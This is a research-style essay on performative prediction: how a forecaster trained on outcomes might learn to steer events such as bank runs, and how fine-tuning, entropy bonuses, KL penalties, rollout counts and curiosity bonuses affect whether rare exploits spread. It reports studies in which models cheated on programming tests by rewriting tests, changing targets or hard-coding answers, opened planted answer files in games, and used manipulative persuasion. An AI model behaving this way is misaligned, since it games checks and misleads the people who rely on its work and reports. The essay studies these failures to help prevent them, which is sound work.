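Hudson could include the effect of the forecasts in the gradient because the simulated decision-maker followed a known formula. A developer who doesn't know how people will respond has to estimate their response. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced performative gradient descent to do this. The method needs no separate experiments because it uses the changes that training already makes to the model between deployments.

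In the example with q = 0.4 + 0.3p, the developer announces 40% and sees the event happen 52% of the time, then announces 52% and sees it happen 55.6% of the time. The estimated slope of f is:

(0.556 − 0.52) / (0.52 − 0.40) = 0.3

With this estimate, the developer can calculate the full slope of the loss and follow it to 62.5% instead of stopping at 57.1%. In the general method, the developer first makes a few ordinary updates, then uses recent deployments to estimate how the data change with the model's parameters.

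Izzo and colleagues compared performative gradient descent with ordinary retraining in simulations. When setting prices for five products, performative gradient descent found the best prices. Ordinary gradient steps settled on prices that brought in less revenue, and full retraining stayed at the highest price allowed for every product. Performative gradient descent also cut the loss by about 9% on a simulated spam filter and by more than a factor of ten on a regression problem.

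The method is least informative when the model is changing slowly. If the developer has moved the forecast only from 55% to 56%, the event's frequency differs by 0.3 points, and detecting that would take about 430,000 forecasts at each value. Announcing 30% and 90% would make the difference 18 points, which takes about 115 forecasts at each value to detect. Izzo and colleagues' error bound reflects the same trade-off, with one term that grows as the steps get smaller and another that grows as they get larger. Izzo and colleagues also require at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so a developer couldn't apply the method directly to a language model with billions of parameters.

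Their convergence proof assumes that the response has no sudden jumps and that the loss curve has a single valley. The bank example breaks both assumptions. If the forecaster has announced only forecasts of 4%, 5% and 6%, about 5% of the banks have failed in each case, so it estimates that it has no influence and keeps forecasting about 5%.

People may also take time to react. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the method to cases where the data depend on both the current model and the population's state before the model's release. A developer who ignored this delay and measured outcomes too soon after a new forecast would underestimate its effect.

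Another approach is to explore deliberately. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose releasing a spread of different models to learn how the data respond. The data from one release can be used to score any other model, so the only unknown is how the data would have changed under that model. The paper assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, which limits how large that change could be.

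For example, suppose the developer announces 57% many times and the event happens 57.1% of the time, for an average loss of 0.245. On those same outcomes, a forecast of 10% would have lost 0.467. If the slope of f is never steeper than 0.3 in either direction, announcing 10% could have reduced that loss to 0.354 at best, which is still worse than 0.245. The developer can therefore rule out 10% without announcing it. Repeating the calculation for every forecast shows that only those between about 54% and 68% could have the best score.

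The algorithm works in rounds. In each, it releases models spaced across the remaining candidates, discards those that can't be best, and then repeats the process with finer spacing. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure its cost as regret, the total extra loss from releasing models other than the best one. They prove that after T releases, and apart from smaller terms, regret grows at most in proportion to:

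T^((d+1)/(d+2))

Here d describes how many nearly optimal models the algorithm has to tell apart. If d is 1, cutting the average regret per release to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many releases. If d is 10, halving it takes about 4,000 times as many. When the developer knows that the response is a straight line, regret grows only with the square root of T, because a few well-chosen releases reveal the whole response.

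The algorithm can also fail badly if the smoothness assumption is wrong. Suppose the developer of the bank forecaster assumes that the slope never exceeds 0.3, announces 5% and sees 5% of banks fail. On those outcomes, a forecast of 98% would have lost 0.91, and under the assumed limit, influence could reduce that loss only to about 0.64. The algorithm would therefore discard 98%, the best-scoring forecast, without trying it.

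If depositors instead responded over a narrow range, with the chance of failure rising from 5% at a forecast of 60% to 98% at 62%, the slope would be about 46. An algorithm that allowed for a slope that steep could find the steering forecast. But to estimate the loss of every forecast to within 0.01, it would have to try about 2,300 evenly spaced forecasts, compared with 15 for a slope of 0.3. It would also have to announce forecasts above 62% for sound banks, and 98% of those banks would fail.

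## What pretraining and fine-tuning make likely before reinforcement starts

The bank forecaster in the threshold example explored only by adding noise, so it almost never reached the forecasts that start a run. A language model has other ways to reach them. Unlike a randomly initialised network, it can write an alarming warning on request, because its training text includes campaign speeches, market rumours, accounts of bank runs and textbook explanations of self-fulfilling prophecies.

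That ability doesn't show how likely the warning is when a prompt only asks for a forecast, which is the probability that matters to the sampling argument. Turner concedes in a 2025 note that pretraining can make thoughts about reward available early, but he doesn't say how common they are. Fine-tuning can raise or lower the probability before reinforcement learning begins. The cleanest measurement of this effect comes from a coding task.

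### Seeding a cheat with a few examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies cheating on a test harness, the program that checks whether code works, and doesn't involve forecasting. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle, such as using 6, 83, 96 and 10 once each to reach 57. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model must return both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends on the test result and the answer's format. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle, so they can count cheats exactly.

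Of eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although cheating would have earned them the same reward. Analyzing the reward alone would have shown the same loophole for all eight models.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a fine-tuning stage. They collected about 16,000 attempts from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked when it couldn't find a solution.

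After fine-tuning on this data, the models that had previously resisted still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Most then learned to cheat, some within 100 steps. The cheating rate peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this resistance, but they did not test this.

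To check that the cheating examples were responsible, the researchers removed those examples from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure they tried.

A rough calculation shows how so few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose a fine-tuned model cheats in 1.2% of its rollouts, and each training step uses 32 puzzles with eight rollouts each. A step then contains about three cheating rollouts. If one rollout cheats and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure −0.4. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most on puzzles the model can't solve, which is where o4-mini had cheated.

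A successful edit to the test always earns the full reward, whereas a forecast that influences the outcome rarely earns a reward that stands out so clearly. If both behaviors started out equally likely, a forecaster would therefore usually learn to steer outcomes more slowly than a model would learn to edit tests.

### The share of cheating examples and the kind of cheat

Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Keeping the size fixed let them separate the effect of the share of cheats from the effect of dataset size. They used three models with about 3 billion parameters each.

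| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% cheating after reinforcement | about 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

A larger share of cheating examples made cheating start earlier in all three models and become more common in two of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, their share seems to have mattered more than their number. About 190 cheats among 15,599 examples left its cheating rate below 20%, but 100 among 2,000 raised it to about 80%. In the chatbot experiments with 2% gameable users, the number of relevant examples seemed to matter more than their share, but those examples came from reinforcement learning rather than the stage before it.

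Fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may also reduce cheating. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, compared with the 19% it reached after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheats. These figures come from different measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive. The honest examples may have reduced cheating by teaching the model to solve more of the puzzles, leaving fewer on which cheating would have earned extra reward.

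The examples also seem to have influenced which cheat a model learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. On the puzzle above, it tried several expressions, found one that equalled 175, and replaced the target of 57 with 175. Changing the target is a small step from an honest attempt, whereas rewriting the test is a different idea, which o4-mini's examples supplied. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

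The cheating carried over to other coding tasks. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, Khalifa and colleagues found that the share of cheats among solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages. The models cheated differently here, by writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. A language model judged which solutions were cheats, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. The researchers leave open whether the effect extends beyond code, so these results don't show that cheating examples from programming would make a forecaster more likely to steer outcomes.

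The cheats entered the data because the researchers kept every attempt that passed, and forecasting developers could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer collects published forecasts from a strong model and fine-tunes a smaller one only on those with a Brier loss below 0.1. For a bank with an even chance of a run, an honest forecast of 50% always has a loss of 0.25, so the filter discards it. If a forecast of 90% raises the chance of a run to 90%, the filter keeps that forecast nine times in ten. The smaller model would then learn from a dataset with a far higher share of forecasts that influence the outcome than the stronger model normally produces. If the developer used already resolved questions instead, the filter could favour overconfident forecasts that happened to be right, but none of them would have influenced the outcome.

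### Persuasive ability and inclination to persuade

Recent models are very good at changing people's minds when told to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main one, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points even after choosing the issues and doing paid research. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

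The researchers prompted the models to persuade, so these results measure ability. They suggest that a forecaster could write a convincing warning about a bank, but they don't show how often it would do so when asked for a probability. The AI could also respond to each person's objections in the conversations, which isn't possible in a printed forecast.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to measuring inclination. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of moving people towards one side of an issue. When they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies in policy discussions contained one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people, 8.8% did. So a model can use manipulative tactics without being told to, though this one was still told to influence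 people. How often the model used these tactics also didn't consistently predict how many people changed their minds, so counting them in a forecaster's output would be a poor measure of its influence.

Even without any such instruction, models almost always use persuasive techniques if the term is defined broadly enough. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five models answered everyday questions taken from Reddit. Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies to the same posts. But the most common technique was a logical appeal, found in about 69% of the models' replies, and by that standard almost any forecast that came with reasons would be persuasive. Threats and appeals to urgency are closer to the language that might start a bank run. Threats appeared only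 in the human replies, and appeals to urgency were rare or absent in the models' replies.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, used a narrower measure, counting replies in which a model argued for a claim that a simulated user doubted. Without being told to persuade, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct argued for 91% of harmless factual claims and 23% of conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. Its rate for conspiracy theories rose to 59%, and its rate for plainly harmful claims, such as a call to kidnap someone, rose from 0% to 4%.

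This resembles the seeding in *Countdown-Code*, with persuasion instead of test tampering. A newspaper that fine-tuned its forecaster to write lively, one-sided columns might likewise make it more likely to write a column that influences depositors, even if none of the training examples mentioned a bank. The persuasion experiment used a single small model, however, and counted attempts without measuring whether they would have changed anyone's mind.

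### What makes steering less likely

Safety training can make harmful outputs so rare that they never get reinforced, as it seems to have done for some of the chatbots that Eshuijs and colleagues trained. It might similarly keep a forecaster from alarming depositors. But safety training mainly teaches models to recognise harmful requests and advice, and forecasting 62% when the honest figure is 57% doesn't look like either. Safety training is likely to protect more against dramatic warnings than against small exaggerations.

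A habit of hedging also makes a model less likely to steer outcomes. Before fine-tuning, the model in *Emergent Persuasion* typically acknowledged several sides of a claim, and a forecaster with the same habit would tend to avoid extreme probabilities on uncertain questions. Training on resolved questions reinforces this habit when the training works well, but standard GRPO can instead push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. If a developer then trained such a model on open questions and published its forecasts, they would often be extreme from the start, and training could reinforce any that came true because people had read them.

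The output format also matters, because a forecaster that can give only a number has far less room for argument than one that writes a column. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

A forecast can influence people even if it is only a number. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that the public price in a prediction market can help bring about the predicted event when people know that everyone else has seen it too. Depositors might ignore an essay about a bank but withdraw their money after seeing a widely reported 90% chance that it will fail, because each expects the others to withdraw. A public forecast can also make the predicted event less likely, for example if a candidate's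 supporters stay home because victory looks certain.

Restricting the output to a number also makes each possible forecast easier to sample, since there are far fewer percentages than columns. When the model is unsure about a question, it may well output 50% in some rollouts and 80% in others. The restriction therefore weakens each steering forecast but may make such forecasts more common in the samples.

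### Models whose forecasts set a market price

The closest published measurement of what models do when their forecasts affect the outcome comes from a simulated market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed six copies of a language model in a market for 50 rounds, and repeated this with 15 models. In each round, every agent forecast the next round's price, and the current price followed from those forecasts:

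price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Here, 3 is the asset's average dividend and 0.05 is the interest rate. An agent earned up to 1,300 points per round, and its earnings fell with the squared forecast error, reaching zero when the forecast was off by more than 7. The instructions explained that higher forecasts raise demand for the asset but didn't give the formula. The researchers did no reinforcement learning, so the results reflect what the models would do at the start of such training.

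The market makes a wide range of shared forecasts almost come true. If every agent forecasts 60, the value that the asset's dividends justify, the price is exactly 60. If every agent forecasts 100 in every round, the price is 98.1, and each agent still earns about 1,204 points.

Four models, including OpenAI's o3, produced a price bubble in every run, meaning a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Three models, including GPT-5 Mini, stayed at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts. In the original experiment with people, five of six markets had bubbles.

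The bubbles seem to have come from extrapolation. Agents saw the price rising and forecast a further rise, which pushed it higher. This resembles the drift in Kosoy's example, where a predictor fulfils its own prophecies without trying to. The agents probably were not doing it for the score. Five Qwen3-14B agents, which form bubbles, earned only about 390 to 410 points per round when Saxena and colleagues put them in a market with one other model. Each agent also had little power over the price, and raising its own forecast by 10 moved the price by only about 1.6.

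In those mixed markets, Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60, then started predicting the other agents' forecasts and basing its own on those predictions. It earned 536 points per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position, and its presence made the market more volatile. A forecaster that steers outcomes needs to anticipate how others will react, and Gemini-3-Flash did this without having been trained on this game. But it did so to follow the price, and the researchers didn't test whether any agent chose a forecast in order to move it.

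Earlier experiments found calmer markets. In del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents moved towards the equilibrium price both when higher forecasts lowered the price and, more slowly, when they raised it. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that agents that traded and made forecasts mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value. A developer can't assume one model's behaviour in such a market will carry over to the next model.

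### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have measured how often current models issue steering forecasts unprompted. Asking the models wouldn't settle it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did across nine evaluations and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself worked just as well. To find out, a developer would have to sample the models' forecasts directly.

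The sampling should happen before any training on outcomes, using questions for which the experimenter has decided how readers will respond. Each question would come in two versions, one saying that a newspaper will print the forecast and one saying that nobody will read it. A difference between the answers wouldn't be enough to show steering, because an honest forecaster also accounts for how readers will respond. If publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability q = 0.4 + 0.3p, the honest published forecast is 57.1%, and only exaggerated forecasts up to about 68% would score better.

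Large effects are easier to classify. For the sound bank in the threshold example, the experimenter could describe the depositors' behaviour in the prompt and count the forecasts above 81%, the level above which causing a run brings a higher reward. A second test without the description would show whether the model already knows how depositors behave. Repeating both tests with the forecast given as a bare number and as a written column, and after each stage of fine-tuning, would show which formats and stages make steering more likely.

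The experiment would need many samples, because even if none of 100 forecasts steers, the true rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 forecasts with no steering, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000. Rates this low still matter, because in the earlier table a run of 100,000 episodes would probably contain a steering sample at 0.1% but probably not at 0.01%.

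## Entropy bonuses, more samples and curiosity

A forecaster that initially steers once in 10,000 attempts could be steering in most of them by the end of reinforcement learning, or it could have stopped altogether. Which happens depends partly on settings the developer chooses for other reasons, such as how strongly training rewards varied outputs and how many rollouts it samples for each question.

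These settings matter only when a forecast can change the event and the reward reflects the change. With enough samples, the learner would then learn to influence the event, and exploration affects whether this happens in an ordinary training run.

### Rewarding variety and penalizing change

Developers can keep a policy from narrowing by adding an entropy bonus, β H(π), to the reward. They can also subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

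τ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and τ sets the penalty's strength. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they become more different. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that this penalty also preserves entropy, because it keeps the policy close to a stable reference.

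An entropy bonus pushes all outputs towards equal probability, so it makes a steering forecast more likely if the model almost never issues one. The penalty instead pulls each output towards its prior probability, so a forecast that was rare before training tends to stay rare.

The penalty's effect has an exact form. The best policy maximizes the average reward minus the penalty. At that policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so r(a) − τ log[π(a)/π₀(a)] must have the same value for every output. Solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ). If a steering forecast and an honest one are the only options, and steering earns Δ more on average, dividing one probability by the other gives:

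final odds of steering = prior odds of steering × exp(Δ/τ)

The table applies this to a gain of 0.1.

| Penalty strength τ | Odds multiply by | Final rate from a 0.01% prior | Final rate from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | about 148 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.05 | about 7.4 | 0.07% | 7% |

A fivefold change in τ therefore determines whether a behaviour that starts at 0.01% becomes dominant or stays very rare. The prior matters less here than it did for discovery. Steering becomes as likely as not when τ equals Δ divided by the logarithm of the prior odds against it, so the required τ is about 0.011 for a prior of 0.01%. Making steering 10,000 times rarer lowers that τ only to about 0.005, but makes the first sample of steering take 10,000 times as long to appear.

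The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. In the two-output example from the sampling argument, where θ is the logarithm of the odds of steering and θ₀ is its starting value, the average update becomes:

average change in θ = α ε(1 − ε)[Δ − τ(θ − θ₀)]

At the start θ equals θ₀, so the penalty is zero and does not change the update. The penalty grows only as steering becomes more common. It therefore does little to stop a learner from discovering that steering is rewarded, but it limits how much the learner comes to steer.

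With an entropy bonus, the bracket becomes Δ − βθ. For a forecast with a probability of 0.01%, θ is about −9.2, so a β of 0.01 adds 0.092 to an advantage of 0.1 and nearly doubles the initial push. The bonus raises the probability of a rare forecast even if that forecast scores no better than the honest one. The final odds are exp(Δ/β), whatever the prior was. With β at 0.05 and an advantage of 0.1, the predictor ends up steering 88% of the time, while a KL penalty of the same strength held this to 0.07%.

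The sound bank from the threshold example shows how much this can matter for a forecaster that outputs only a number. A forecast of 98% scored 0.028 better than the honest 5%, but ordinary noise almost never produced it. If the forecaster can announce any whole percentage, the best policy under an entropy bonus of 0.05 starts a run about 60% of the time. Under a KL penalty of 0.05, the probability of a 98% forecast would rise from a prior of 0.01% to less than 0.02%. An entropy bonus is less targeted for a forecaster that writes columns, because it spreads probability over all possible next tokens and most sequences of random tokens are nonsense.

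Both calculations assume that Δ is in the units the learner uses. Standard GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a gain of 0.1 becomes a gain of 2. With a penalty of τ = 0.05, that gain multiplies the odds by exp(40), so the penalty provides effectively no restraint. A developer can't judge a penalty's strength from τ without knowing how rewards are scaled.

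### How reinforcement narrows a language model

Without either term, reinforcement learning tends to quickly make a language model's output less varied. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. The average entropy of the models' next-token choices dropped sharply at the start of training and kept falling to near zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

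Their explanation concerns which outputs earn reward. With A(a) for the advantage of output a, the change in entropy after one policy-gradient step is approximately:

−α Cov[log π(a), π(a) A(a)]

The covariance is positive when the outputs the model already favours also score well. This was true throughout training, so entropy fell. Reinforcing a rare output with a high advantage raises entropy. A steering forecast that starts to spread would therefore make the policy more varied for a while on the few questions where steering works. A developer who tracks only the average over all questions would probably still see entropy falling.

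*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same process in a single agent that searches for information. In the reported run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Reinforcing the winning outputs concentrated probability on them, which left fewer alternatives to sample and made further concentration likely.

Narrowing affects rare outputs far more than common ones. Suppose training sharpens the policy as much as halving its sampling temperature, which squares the odds. The probability of a steering forecast would then fall from 0.01% to 0.000001%. Over 1,000 episodes in which a forecast can influence the event, the expected number of steering forecasts drops from 0.1 to 0.00001. If the policy narrows before the developer starts publishing forecasts, the learner may have almost no chance of trying a steering forecast once its forecasts can affect events. It has the best chance of finding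 one if its forecasts can influence events in the first few hundred steps, before the policy narrows.

Real models lose variety unevenly across prompts. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that its entropy fell faster on prompts like those in training than on others. Less diverse training data worsened the drop in entropy. By analogy, a forecaster trained on thousands of similar questions about past events would lose variety in its answers, especially on forecasting questions.

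Cui and colleagues proposed a law for how accuracy rises as entropy falls. Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve R = b − a exp(H), where a and b depend on the model and the data, so accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy falls to zero. By fitting the curve to the first 36 steps, they could predict final accuracy to within about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. However, they noted that other studies had found different patterns, and later experiments by Jin and colleagues give reason to doubt that models must lose variety to gain accuracy. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level, and grew until entropy recovered. This kept entropy near its starting level, while accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and passed that of the model trained without the bonus.

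Simple versions of the standard remedies did worse. In tests by Cui and colleagues, entropy bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A bonus of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that raising the sampling temperature delays the collapse in entropy but does not prevent it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the collapse to uncontrolled exploration across long outputs and a vast number of possible tokens, and calls for exploration aimed at particular parts of the output.

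Targeted methods have worked better. Cui and colleagues penalized changes only on the small fraction of tokens whose updates contributed most to the loss of entropy. Average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Another method loosens the limit on how much a single batch can raise a token's probability. Jin and colleagues found that increasing this limit from the usual 20% to 28% prevented the collapse, because rare tokens that had earned reward could then gain more.

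Developers therefore have a reason to protect rare, successful outputs that is unrelated to steering. A limit that lets an unusual proof spread also lets an unusual forecast spread, since the update uses only the output's probability and its reward. The same changes can also make a forecaster less overconfident. In the model that Jin and colleagues studied, ordinary training raised the probabilities of right and wrong answers alike and narrowed the gap between them. A positive entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative one made it worse. These were probabilities of generated text, which may not match the probabilities that a model states in a forecast.

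### More rollouts and the order of questions

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how training settings change the spread of a rare exploit, in this case cheating on programming problems. It covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem (16 to 64).

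In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the solution but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and a pass from that version counted toward the reward. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing, whether or not the pass was real. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts cheated. They counted a solution as cheating if it included a test that was too weak, even when the solution itself was correct.

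The initial rate of cheating did not determine onset. One policy that cheated more often before training took considerably longer to reach the halfway mark than one that cheated less. Under the sampling argument, a lower starting rate should delay discovery if everything else is equal, but policies can also differ in other ways, including how strongly reward for a cheat on one problem raises cheating on others.

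Chance also affected the onset of cheating. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training setups ten times with the larger model. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by an average of 23.5%, although the settings were identical. The prediction was exactly right every time for one setup, which had less than half the usual learning rate. The researchers recorded runs that never reached the halfway mark as reaching it on the last step, so the typical run in this setup probably ended before cheating took over.

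Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues explain that when cheats are rare, more rollouts make training more likely to find and reinforce one. But they measured onset in steps, and with 16 problems per step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem raised the samples per step from 256 to 1,024. A run can therefore reach onset in fewer steps and still use more samples.

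In a simplified case where one rollout in a group of G cheats successfully and the rest all score the same, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 rollouts and 7.9 for 64. A larger group is more likely to contain a cheat, but each rollout has less weight in the group's average update, and these two effects cancel when cheats are rare. The average push towards cheating is therefore proportional to √(G − 1), so quadrupling the rollouts roughly doubles the push per step and halves it per sample.

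Forecasting on real events works differently, because all the rollouts for one question share an outcome. In the earlier example, a newspaper printed one of several forecasts at random, and the group contained one steering forecast of 90% and honest forecasts of 50%. With four rollouts, the steering forecast had an expected advantage of −0.06. The same calculation gives −0.13 with 16 rollouts and −0.15 with 64, because the newspaper becomes less likely to print the steering forecast. More rollouts per question would make this forecaster less likely to learn to steer, unless steering forecasts were already common in the group.

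The order of the problems had a large effect on cheating. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made cheating begin earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few honest successes to compete with cheating. For a forecaster, the closest equivalent to a hard problem may be an event with nearly even odds. An honest forecast of 50% always loses 0.25, so the forecaster has the most to gain from steering such events, and a schedule that saved them for the end would group them similarly.

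Deng and colleagues built a simulator to find safer orders without training a model on each one. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a cheat or something else. At each step it samples rollouts from those probabilities, then updates the probabilities, including those for problems outside the current batch. They fitted the simulator to ten runs with the smaller model and used it on the larger one. Its median onset predictions were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of predicting from five real runs with the same settings. They then designed several new problem orders and chose the four that did best in simulation. In real training, onset came 96.6% later with these than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was slightly better.

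The simulator also identified problems from which cheating was most likely to spread. One of them asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and a sampled solution returned the right answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. In the runs where the prompt displayed example tests, this kind of hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate, so counting the most frequent failures before training would not have predicted it.

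To predict when steering appears with this method, a developer would need reference runs in which some forecasters had learned to steer, probably with simulated readers. The method also has to assume a starting probability for behaviour that never appears in the samples. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem to estimate the starting probabilities and replaced any estimate of zero with a small positive number. The simulator's prediction of when such behaviour first appears therefore depends on the number they chose.

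### The first discovery and what follows it

Models can also explore without parameter updates, by trying things and remembering the results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games to play alongside a simulated file system that contained planted ways to cheat, such as a file with the answer. A program recorded every time a model opened the file, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated.

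In one experiment by Roth and colleagues, models played ten games of Wordle in a row with all earlier games kept in context. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setup. The other three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often played several games before cheating for the first time, but then almost always cheated again. Part of this jump is probably because cheating gets easier once a model has found the file and knows where to look. The runs with an early cheat may also have been the ones most disposed to cheating from the start, which could explain some of the jump.

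Another test separated willingness to cheat from discovering how to do it. Roth and colleagues hid the answer file at six levels of difficulty, from a location stated in the prompt to an encrypted file deep in a crowded directory. The benefit of having the answer was the same at every level. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to search for it. This result fits the claim that a learner doesn't exploit an incentive until it comes across a way to do so, though the models might have read the file simply because the prompt mentioned it.

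Most models also cheated more when the researchers made the games harder, for example by allowing two guesses in Wordle instead of six. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

A forecaster that kept notes on its published forecasts and their outcomes could in principle go through the same sequence of discovery and repetition, but it would have more trouble recognizing its success. The answer file shows the correct word at once, while a single bank run after a 90% forecast might have happened anyway. The notes would have to cover a number of forecasts before the effect became clear.

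### Rewards for novelty

An entropy bonus favours varied outputs without regard to what they lead to. A curiosity bonus pays for unfamiliar observations, so it can draw an agent towards unfamiliar consequences. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks for this. One has random parameters that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first network's output for whatever the agent observes, and its error is the bonus:

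bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here s is the observation, f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. The error is large for an observation unlike any the agent has seen before, and it shrinks as similar observations recur. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a point, agents with this bonus scored higher than the average human player.

Suppose a developer gave the bank forecaster a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar news that follows its forecasts. The first reports of a bank run would bring a large bonus, which would reinforce whatever forecast came before them, even if that forecast scored badly for accuracy. The bonus could therefore push the learner past a threshold that the accuracy score penalizes it for approaching. After many bank runs, the reports would be familiar and the bonus would fade, but by then the learner would have scores for forecasts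 that steer the outcome, which it might otherwise never have issued.

A bonus for surprising outcomes would work against the accuracy score's incentive to make outcomes predictable. Suppose the developer rewarded the forecaster with η times the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. If a bank has an even chance of a run and the forecaster honestly says 50%, the average surprise is 0.69 and the Brier loss is 0.25. Steering the chance to 90% and announcing 90% cuts the loss to 0.09 but also cuts the surprise to 0.33. If η is above about 0.43, the lost surprise outweighs the better forecast and the learner does best by leaving the bank uncertain, but below that it still does better by steering.

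Random network distillation doesn't create this lasting preference for uncertainty, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation. Heads and tails soon become familiar, even though the next toss is unpredictable. The bonus therefore conflicts with accuracy mainly while outcomes are still new.

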